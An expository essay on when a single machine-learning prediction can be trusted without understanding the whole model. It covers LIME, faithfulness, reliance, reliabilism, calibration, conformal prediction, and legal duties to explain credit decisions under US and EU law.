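# Trusting a Single Model Prediction Without Understanding the Whole Model

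## Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Suppose a doctor uses a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past patient records to link symptoms with diseases. She enters a patient's symptoms, and the model returns only "flu". She cannot retrace how it reached that answer, but she has to decide whether to treat the patient for flu, order a test, or ignore the output and use her own judgement. A loan officer looking at a credit score is in much the same position, as is anyone who acts on a chatbot's answer.

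*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses the flu case to introduce LIME, a method for explaining a model's outputs one at a time. It begins by distinguishing two meanings of trust. Trusting a prediction means trusting it enough to act on it. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is deployed on real cases. A "prediction" here is any output of a model for one input, such as a diagnosis or a chatbot's answer, whether or not it concerns the future.

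The decision to trust a prediction and the decision to trust a model usually fall to different people. A doctor decides whether to trust the prediction for each patient. The hospital decides whether to install the model, or an engineer chooses among several candidate models before any is used on patients. A model that is right about 95 patients in 100 may well be worth installing, but the doctor still has to decide whether to trust its prediction for the current patient, who may be one of the other five.

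A user can also have good reason to trust some predictions from a model that is unreliable overall. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time. This is no better than chance, so nobody would want to deploy it as it stands. But if an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another, a user can sensibly act on some of its predictions, although its overall accuracy is unchanged. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can see what separates its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

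### The basic terms

The doctor is using a *black-box model*, one whose workings its user cannot follow because they are hidden or too complex. She sees symptoms go in and "flu" come out. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines the term relative to a particular stakeholder, so the same model could be a glass box to its developers and a black box to the doctor.

A *local explanation* describes why the model gave a particular output for a particular input ("flu, mainly because of the sneezing and the headache"). A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves over all its inputs ("across all patients, fever raises the flu score more than any other symptom"). Some models, such as a five-line checklist, are simple enough that a reader can get the explanation from the model itself. A black box needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which comes from a separate procedure applied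 to the finished model. For example, a program can rerun the flu model on altered copies of the patient's record and note how the output changes, which is roughly how LIME works.

LIME produces a *feature attribution*, a local explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the model's output. In Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example, sneezing and headache have weights in favour of flu, and the absence of fatigue has a weight against it. These weights are meant to help the doctor because she can check them against her knowledge of medicine. She has some reason to accept the diagnosis if the symptoms with the largest weights are ones she would have looked at herself, and a reason to reject it if the largest weight belongs to something irrelevant.

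That argument works only if the explanation is true of the model. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model actually does. If the explanation's weights point to the headache but the model responded to the patient's postcode, the explanation is unfaithful, and the doctor may accept the diagnosis for a reason that played no part in it. Faithfulness also matters legally. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that lenders in the United States who refuse someone a loan must state their principal reasons, and that those reasons must reflect the real basis of the decision. Faithfulness is hard to check because established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

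*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes whether an explanation faithfully describes how a model reached its decision from whether the decision is correct. A model could correctly diagnose flu, for example, while the explanation misstates how it reached that diagnosis. An accurate explanation can also accompany a wrong diagnosis, and this is when it could help the doctor most, since it would show her where the model made its mistake.

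People usually judge a model as a whole by its *held-out accuracy*, the share of correct predictions on data that the developers kept back from training. If the flu model gets 940 of 1,000 held-out records right, its held-out accuracy is 94%. This figure can be misleading when the model has picked up a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the right answer in the training data but not when the model is in use.

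Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from old internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it reached 94% held-out accuracy. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same patterns, so relying on these words raised the classifier's test accuracy. On a fresh set of web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a similar problem in medical data, where the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict.

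### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Ribeiro and colleagues defined trust in a prediction by the action that follows from it, which conflates an attitude with a behaviour. Later work on human use of AI mostly separates the two. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) use a 2004 definition by John Lee and Katrina See, in which trust is the user's expectation that the system will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the user. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy with respect to a particular "contract", such as diagnosing correctly or not discriminating by race, if it is capable of keeping that contract.

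Any of these can be present without the others. The doctor may have complete confidence in a bad model or none in a good one. She may also follow advice she doubts because forty people are waiting. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among students, who trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, largely because it was easy to reach and they could ask it things anonymously. This finding comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it is better evidence of how students describe their choices than of how often they make them.

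Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies that both set out to measure trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and explanations increased trust, measured as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine. In the other, people tried to understand a university admissions algorithm, and explanations made no difference to trust as measured by a questionnaire. These results do not contradict each other, since the first is about behaviour and the second about attitude. A claim that explanations "increase trust" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers measured.

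Even a real increase in trust may not be warranted. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust the model, secretly making the model worse, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, something else caused it, perhaps an attractive screen design. Users may find it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom a series of AI assessments of skin lesions and asked how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The participants could hardly tell the three questions apart.

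### Four ways a decision can go

The doctor needs to follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. If something makes the doctor trust the model more in general, she will follow it more often whether it is right or wrong, so she will treat more patients correctly in the first case and more patients wrongly in the second.

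How often a doctor follows a model is a poor measure of how well she is doing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with a calculation, adapted here to patients. A model predicts whether each of 300 patients has flu, and it is right about 200 of them. The doctor follows it for 200 patients and overrides it for 100. If she overrides exactly the 100 wrong predictions, every patient gets the right diagnosis. If she instead overrides 100 correct predictions, she makes those diagnoses wrong and leaves the model's 100 errors in place, so only a third of the patients get the right diagnosis. The model and the rate at which she follows it are the same in both cases, and only her ability to tell good predictions from bad ones differs.

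In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured all four outcomes in an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants received advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with a written explanation.

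| What happened | Name | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right, user followed | appropriate reliance | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Advice right, user overrode | under-reliance | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Advice wrong, user followed | over-reliance | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Advice wrong, user overrode | appropriate reliance | 10.9% | 8.9% |

Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% with the richer display, entirely because people followed the advice more often. They also followed wrong advice slightly more, though that change could be chance, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that anyone had become better at spotting errors. The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the advice already was. If it had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have gained less than one percentage point instead of five. A participant who accepted every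 verdict without reading anything would have scored 75%, well above either group.

Sorting decisions into these four cases requires knowing what the person thought before seeing the model's advice. If the doctor had already settled on flu before she looked at the screen, her agreement with the model is not reliance, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves such cases out of its count. Most experiments therefore ask people to decide once on their own and again after seeing the advice, as did 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

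The other difficulty is that the cases are sorted in hindsight. A doctor who follows an excellent model on the one day it fails has over-relied by definition, though she may have had good reason to follow it. When she decides, she does not know which of the four cases she is in and can use only the evidence she already has. Jacovi and colleagues compare two doctors whom a patient might believe, one with a long history of correct diagnoses and another who cites respectable studies to support her recommendations. A model's track record corresponds to the first doctor's history, and an explanation of its prediction is supposed to serve the same purpose as the second doctor's citations.

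That leaves three questions, each building on the last. The first is what justifies acting on a single prediction, and how far a track record can justify it when the doctor has no explanation. The second is whether an explanation of that prediction helps her tell if it is a good one. The third is whether reading explanations of many predictions, and finding them sensible, tells her anything about how the model will behave on the cases she never examined. The same questions arise for a language model that writes out its steps along with its answer, since many readers take this *stated reasoning* as the explanation of the answer.

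## Trusting a prediction on the model's track record, without an explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can rely on a black-box model just as they rely on MRI scanners and other equipment they could not explain in detail. Their position, *computational reliabilism*, adapts an older idea in the philosophy of knowledge that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. In Durán and Jongsma's example, a hospital uses a program called dose-AI to calculate chemotherapy doses. The staff do not have to follow the calculation to be justified in trusting a particular dose, because dose-AI gives trustworthy results most of the time.

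The hospital still needs grounds for thinking that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four *reliability indicators* from earlier work on computer simulations by Durán and Nico Formanek:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how they built it.
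- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge: specialists evaluate the system and its results.

Only the history of implementations is a track record in the ordinary sense, while the other indicators are reasons to expect a good record to continue. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, makes this explicit by defining reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. He draws a comparison with a microscope, which scientists trust partly because its makers used the laws of optics and partly because other scientists can accept or reject what someone claims to have seen through it.

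Durán also gives an example in which high accuracy doesn't justify believing a model's prediction. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people who had been convicted of crimes, or were wanted for them, from everyone else. Its AUC was 0.954, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen "criminal" face above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time. (Durán reads this as 95% of faces classified correctly, which is a different measure, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had originally found some real pattern in the photographs. But the pattern may have had nothing to do with crime, and Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing that a stranger is a criminal based on his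 facial features. He concedes in a footnote that a post-hoc explanation could, in principle, reveal this kind of fault.

### Why not require an explanation as well?

Durán and Jongsma's main argument against requiring explanations is that explanations move the problem of trust elsewhere. Suppose one program makes a prediction from a scan, and a second produces a heatmap of the parts of the scan that influenced the prediction. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the heatmap describes the first program correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque to her.

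This argument is weaker than it looks. If tests can justify trust in dose-AI without anyone understanding it, they can also justify trust in the program that draws the heatmap, and a reliabilist has no special reason to accept one and refuse the other. The argument does establish that an explanation needs evidence of its own before it can support anything else.

The history of medicine also suggests that, in a field where theories often fail, a careful test of whether something works can be better evidence than an explanation of why it should. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Some treatments with convincing explanations turned out to be harmful. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much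 breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

The comparison with drugs also sets a demanding standard for models, one that held-out accuracy alone does not meet. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions after trials in patients, and from 2006 to 2015 about half of the drugs that entered the last phase of trials failed.

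### Replies in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many models change as they receive new data, and the world changes too. They imagine a model that correctly learns to diagnose more serious cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may exaggerate the severity of cancer there, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Nobody would notice, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a patient whom the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators would miss it.

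Véliz and colleagues also ask whether doctors would trust a reliable black box too much. People tend to overestimate the reliability of systems that support their decisions, and they suggest that being able to retrace a recommendation might offer some protection. They present this as an open empirical question.

Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, objects that Durán and Jongsma conflate different kinds of opacity. If a model is opaque because its mathematics does not match the way people reason, it isn't obvious why a method that translates between the two could never help. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They deny that it is always necessary, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

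In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that others can add to their list of indicators, and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. They accept a commentator's suggestion that estimates of a model's uncertainty could be another indicator. They also expect doctors, at a minimum, to understand the input data and judge whether an output is reasonable. These clarifications make the theory more plausible but less definite, since Durán and Jongsma do not rank the indicators or say how much evidence is enough. Adding regular re-testing to the list could answer the factory example, provided that somebody runs a test that can detect overtreatment.

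### When the average does not fit the patient

Suppose a model has diagnosed 1,000 patients, and later tests have established what each of them had.

| Patients | Number | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common presentation | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Rare presentation | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The model is reliable in the sense that it is right 95% of the time. But a doctor whose patient has a rare presentation would be wrong to rely on that figure, because the chance of an error for that patient is about one in three, rather than one in twenty.

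Reliabilism therefore needs a way to decide which range of cases the record should cover. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose work Durán discusses in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, argues that without one, nobody can say how reliable a process is. Engineers got the range wrong with the Ariane 5 rocket. They reused software modules from Ariane 4, where the navigation system had worked properly, but the new rocket had different flight dynamics. About 37 seconds after launch, its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that one part of the software could store, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

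Choosing a range of cases is hard because every patient belongs to many groups. A patient may have a rare presentation, be over seventy and live near a factory, and the model's accuracy may differ for each group. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) describes the *reference class problem* as the problem of choosing a suitable group when the evidence varies between groups. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer records. If the model was right about four of only five similar patients, 80% is a poor estimate of its accuracy for such patients.

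Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions instead of one. Someone with a single forecast about one patient has almost nothing to check it against. A hospital with thousands of records can compare the model's forecasts with outcomes in many overlapping groups and correct the forecasts where they are off. These corrections can still miss a patient who differs from others in an important way that nobody recorded.

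Choosing the range is especially hard with language models because people ask them about almost anything. For example, a user can't use GPT-5.1's 75% accuracy in the used-car experiment to judge how far to trust its answer about a drug interaction.

Some errors also matter more than others. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, argued that a single error can be serious enough to make it unreasonable to keep treating a model as reliable, even if it hardly changes the model's average performance. Durán's example is a face-recognition system that places an innocent person at a crime scene. He defends reliabilism by tracing such errors to an inadequate, incorrect or missing indicator. That is plausible for Ariane 5, where formal verification of the reused module would have caught the fault. But this defense helps less when someone has to make a decision before the fault is discovered.

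### Confidence in the single case

If the model returns a probability with each diagnosis, a doctor has a measure of confidence that is more specific to the individual patient than the model's overall track record. The probability is useful if it has good *calibration*, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the diagnoses that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct.

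To check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, a tester groups past predictions by confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. Suppose a model gave 600 diagnoses with 90% confidence and 510 were right, which is 85%. It gave another 400 with 70% confidence and 280 were right, which is 70%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 percentage points for 60% of the cases and zero for the rest, so the average gap is 3 points. Statisticians call this average the expected calibration error.

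A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about rare patients. If the model in the table above attached 95% confidence to every diagnosis, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 patients, since 950 of the diagnoses were right, but it would overstate its accuracy for rare patients by 27 points. A model that reported 98% for common presentations and 68% for rare ones would be just as well calibrated overall and more useful. The doctor therefore needs to know whether the confidence figures match the model's accuracy for patients similar to hers, as well as overall.

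A language model's "confidence" can refer to two different figures. One is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, which can be low because the same answer could be worded in several ways ("flu" or "influenza"). The other is the percentage it writes when a user asks how sure it is. That percentage is also generated text, and it need not match the probability or the actual rate of correct answers. A tester can check either figure by asking several hundred questions with known answers and counting as before, but the result applies only to questions of that kind.

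**Deciding when to act.** A calibrated probability doesn't settle what the doctor should do, because mistakes have different costs. Suppose a needless treatment costs 1 and a missed disease costs 4, on whatever scale she uses for harm. If the probability of disease is $p$, treating has an expected cost of $1-p$ and not treating has an expected cost of $4p$. Treating is better when

$$4p > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.2.$$

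At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 if she treats this patient and 1.2 if she doesn't. She should therefore treat, even though the patient probably doesn't have the disease.

Durán and Jongsma describe a disagreement of this kind over premature babies. A model detects an increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors give antibiotics immediately, while others wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe they are putting safety first, and both can accept the model's estimate. They disagree about how to weigh the harm of delaying treatment against the harm of side effects. If a model returns only "treat" or "don't treat", its developers have in effect chosen the level of risk that justifies treatment, and neither the doctor nor the parents can see it. Véliz and colleagues raise a similar worry about treatment recommendations that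 contain hidden judgements about pain or length of life.

**Declining to answer.** The model can also abstain when its confidence is low and leave the case to a person. If it abstained on all 100 rare patients in the example, 98% of its remaining diagnoses would be correct. Whether this helps depends on how well doctors diagnose those 100 patients. If they diagnose 80 correctly, the total number of correct diagnoses rises from 950 to 962. If they diagnose only 60 correctly, it falls to 942.

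The costs above also determine when another test is worthwhile. Suppose a test costs 0.5 and settles the matter. Testing has a lower expected cost than treating immediately when $p$ is below 0.5, and a lower expected cost than doing nothing when $p$ is above 0.125. The doctor should therefore order the test when $p$ is between 0.125 and 0.5.

Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, connect this kind of restraint to epistemic humility, a doctor's willingness to acknowledge the limits of her knowledge and tell others about them. Shryock (2026), in *AI's new prescription*, describes a framework from researchers at MIT that adds self-monitoring to existing clinical models. It flags cases where a model's certainty exceeds the supporting evidence and prompts a specific test or a referral to a specialist. Such a system has to identify when the model is likely to fail, but a model that relies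 on a spurious feature can be highly confident when it is wrong.

**Returning several answers.** *Conformal prediction* replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses, and comes with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For a 90% guarantee, it can work like this:

1. The developers keep back 999 patients whose diagnoses they know. For each patient, they take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
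2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as a cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, they include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives flu 0.6, Covid-19 0.25 and a cold 0.1, the set is flu and Covid-19.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has a 90% chance of falling within the first 900, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor or nobody understands it, although a poor model produces larger sets.

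But the 90% is an average over all patients. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 837 of 900 common patients (93%) and only 63 of 100 rare ones (63%), and the total would still be 900 out of 1,000. Developers can calculate a separate cut-off for rare patients, which gives that group its own 90% guarantee if they have enough records and know in advance which patients belong to it. That guarantee is still an average within the group, and it no longer holds if the population changes, such as when the factory closes.

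### Explanations as evidence of reliability

Even if a track record can justify trust without an explanation, an explanation might be useful as one more indicator of reliability. Durán and Jongsma allow for this, but Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, mostly reject it for the model considered on its own. They argue that explanations may help developers find and fix faults, but that afterwards the improved model's test results, not the explanations, justify trusting it. It would be a mistake to trust an explainable model tested on limited data more than a black box that had succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases.

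This is convincing when the varied cases are available, but they often aren't when someone has to choose a model. Explanations required no new data to expose the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", whereas someone had to collect the web pages that revealed the same weakness.

Ferrario and Loi think explanations are better seen as evidence about the doctor and the model working together. They take trust to mean relying on something with little monitoring. A doctor who studies an explanation is monitoring the model closely, so she is not trusting it more, but her patient may have better reason to trust the two together. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a model about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He hesitates to overrule it because, on average, it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. Then a heatmap shows that the parts of the image that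 most influenced the prediction are far from the lesion, and he follows his own judgement.

If the heatmap is faithful, this is a good reason to doubt the prediction. But explanations can also make correct predictions look suspicious, so the pair may not be more reliable overall. In the example of the 1,000 patients, suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, so that overriding a wrong prediction corrects it and overriding a correct one introduces an error. Suppose also that explanations lead the doctor to override half of the model's errors and 5% of its correct diagnoses.

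| Patients | Model alone | Errors corrected | Correct diagnoses spoiled | Doctor and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (900) | 882 | 9 | 44 | 847 |
| Rare (100) | 68 | 16 | 3 | 81 |
| All (1,000) | 950 | 25 | 47 | 928 |

The doctor is quite good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but she still makes the overall result worse because the model makes so few errors on common cases that even her occasional false alarms outweigh her corrections. If she consulted explanations only for rare patients, the total would be 963, which is better than the model alone.

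Ferrario and Loi suggest using explainability as a proxy for the pair's reliability, because large amounts of data on how particular doctors perform with a model are hard to obtain and too sensitive to publish. The example suggests it would be a poor proxy, because the same explanations help one group of patients and harm another. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a more direct indicator, complementarity, which means that a person and a model do better together than either would alone. A hospital can measure it by recording the doctor's first opinion, the model's prediction and the final decision, and comparing all three with what the patient turned out to have.

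## Why one decision is easier to explain than the whole model

The dermatologist who overruled a model because of a heatmap had an explanation of one prediction, but he still didn't know how the model would treat the next lesion. The best-known explanation methods for black-box models aim to explain only single predictions, partly because such an explanation can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model, and partly because it is often the one people need.

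### A shorter account

A decision tree is a model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree of depth 10, meaning one with up to 10 tests in a row, can have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. Describing the whole tree could require listing 1,023 tests and how they connect. But a single case goes through at most 10 tests, and their results fully determine its prediction. If the tree were twice as deep, a case would go through up to 20 tests, while the number of possible leaves would grow to more than a million.

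Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, give an example of a decision tree with only six leaves that predicts whether a patient has a high risk of coronary heart disease. The explanation for one patient, Mr Bender, is a sentence with four conditions: he is at high risk because his body mass index is not healthy and he drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even though he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The explanation of the whole model lists all four rules that lead to "high risk", which contain eleven conditions in total.

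Many other models return a number that changes smoothly with the inputs. For these, the argument relies on slopes instead of paths. Take the curve $x^2$ near $x = 3$, and write $x$ as $3 + h$:

$$(3+h)^2 = 9 + 6h + h^2.$$

The curve $x^2$ equals $9 + 6h + h^2$, where $h = x - 3$. When $h$ is small, $h^2$ is tiny, so the curve is very close to the straight line $9 + 6h$, which has a slope of 6. At $x = 3.1$ the line gives 9.6 and the curve gives 9.61, but at $x = 6$ the line gives 27 and the curve gives 36. "Each extra unit of $x$ adds about 6" therefore describes the curve well only near 3. With 50 inputs, the same approach gives one slope for each input, however complicated the model is elsewhere.

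All of this assumes that the model is simple near the case. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, write that a few features, with steady or even linear effects, will determine a prediction locally "in the best case". Nothing guarantees the best case. Suppose the curve has a small ripple:

$$f(x) = x^2 + 0.1\sin(100(x-3)).$$

This is never more than 0.1 away from $x^2$, so the two curves would look almost the same on a graph. But the slope at $x = 3$ is 16 instead of 6. A line with that slope gives 10.6 at $x = 3.1$, where the rippled curve is at about 9.56. Explaining the output by the exact slope would make $x$ seem nearly three times as important as it is over any useful distance.

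Decision trees have the opposite problem. A tree's output is the same everywhere within a leaf, so a tiny change to any input usually changes nothing, and every slope is zero. Those slopes are accurate, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know why her patient is at high risk. An explanation has to cover a region large enough for the output to change but small enough for the model to be simple within it. Some models have no such region, and researchers have recently stated this limit as a theorem.

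### Reasons someone can act on

Suppose a clerk enters a loan applicant's monthly income as €300 instead of €3,000, and the bank's model rejects her. If the bank told her that it had refused the loan because she earns €300 a month, she could correct the figure. If it told her only that income matters more to the model than anything else, that would be true, but she wouldn't learn about the mistake.

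*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), compares a global explanation to the leaflet that comes with a medicine, which describes ingredients, doses and side effects. A local explanation answers a question such as "Why was my loan denied?" The applicant may need the answer to show that the data were wrong or that the model is faulty. Staff need local explanations too, and in one of the report's examples, a bank officer must understand why a program flagged a customer for possible money laundering before he reports that customer to the police.

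In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim suggest that the right kind of explanation depends on the task. A local explanation suits someone who needs a justification for a particular decision, such as why a bank rejected an application. A global explanation may be more important for scientific understanding or finding bias. They present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test, but the point about bias is hard to dispute. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because she has not been in her job long enough, she can't tell from that reason whether it holds men to the same standard. She would have to know how it treats many other applicants.

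Doshi-Velez and Kim also think some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and tested the problem thoroughly enough to trust the system without one. The second reason is similar to Durán and Jongsma's argument for trusting dose-AI.

A few reasons can be enough to explain a decision. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. Miller finds that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and rarely want every cause. They pick out one or two causes from a list that could be very long. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and a user asks why it did not choose "beetle". The program can answer that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, without describing the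 other features of a spider.

Mr Bender's explanation becomes even shorter if he asks why the tree put him at high risk instead of low risk. Under the other rules, heavy smoking or high cholesterol would also have put him at high risk, so his good results on those two tests are not reasons for the prediction. Since the four rules cover every route to "high risk", drinking less than the limit would be enough to change the result, so his drinking is the only one of the original four conditions needed to answer his question.

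The change that would alter the tree's output may not protect the patient's heart. The tree learned which features go together with heart disease in old records, and some of them may not cause it. Similarly, a refused borrower might move money between accounts to change the model's decision and be no more able to repay the loan.

Somebody also has to decide which reasons to leave out. A bank might prefer to give reasons that sound sensible and omit the ones most likely to lead to a complaint, so a short list can mislead an applicant even if every reason on it is true.

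### Legal duties to give reasons

Laws on automated decisions often require reasons for the individual case, but they differ in which decisions they cover and how much the person is entitled to know.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give their real reasons for refusing credit. A lender can either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. In its official interpretation, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can just read "length of residence". The applicant could probably guess that she had not lived at her address long enough, but she would not learn how long would have been enough.

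The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give these reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The withdrawal removed guidance but left the regulation in place, and in August 2026 the CFPB interpretation still included the duty to give specific reasons. The Bureau has amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

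**The Dun & Bradstreet ruling.** The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision. The GDPR mentions a right to such an explanation only in its introductory paragraphs, called recitals, and not in its main provisions (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*).

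The EU's highest court addressed the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, the kind of contrast Miller describes, might be appropriate. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible enough to count as an explanation.

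The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A firm that wants to protect a secret must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judgment binds national courts that face a similar question, although the Court left the original dispute for the Austrian court to decide.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, even when a person is meaningfully involved. The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions mainly concern decisions without such involvement. Article 86 could therefore help someone whose loan application a bank officer rejected after looking at a credit score. If the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the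 bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This may be less than she needs, because the bank could argue that it has complied by telling her that a low credit score was decisive, without explaining the score.

The right was a late addition. In 2023 CERRE criticised the draft Act for requiring documentation of the whole system but no explanations of individual outputs.

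Article 86's starting date is now uncertain because of an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, dated to 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, 2026). The Omnibus moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The provisions it did not postpone took effect on the original date (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 86 is not one of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, so it may have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems do not apply yet. Someone who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 might first have to argue that it already applies.

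### Which explanations people prefer

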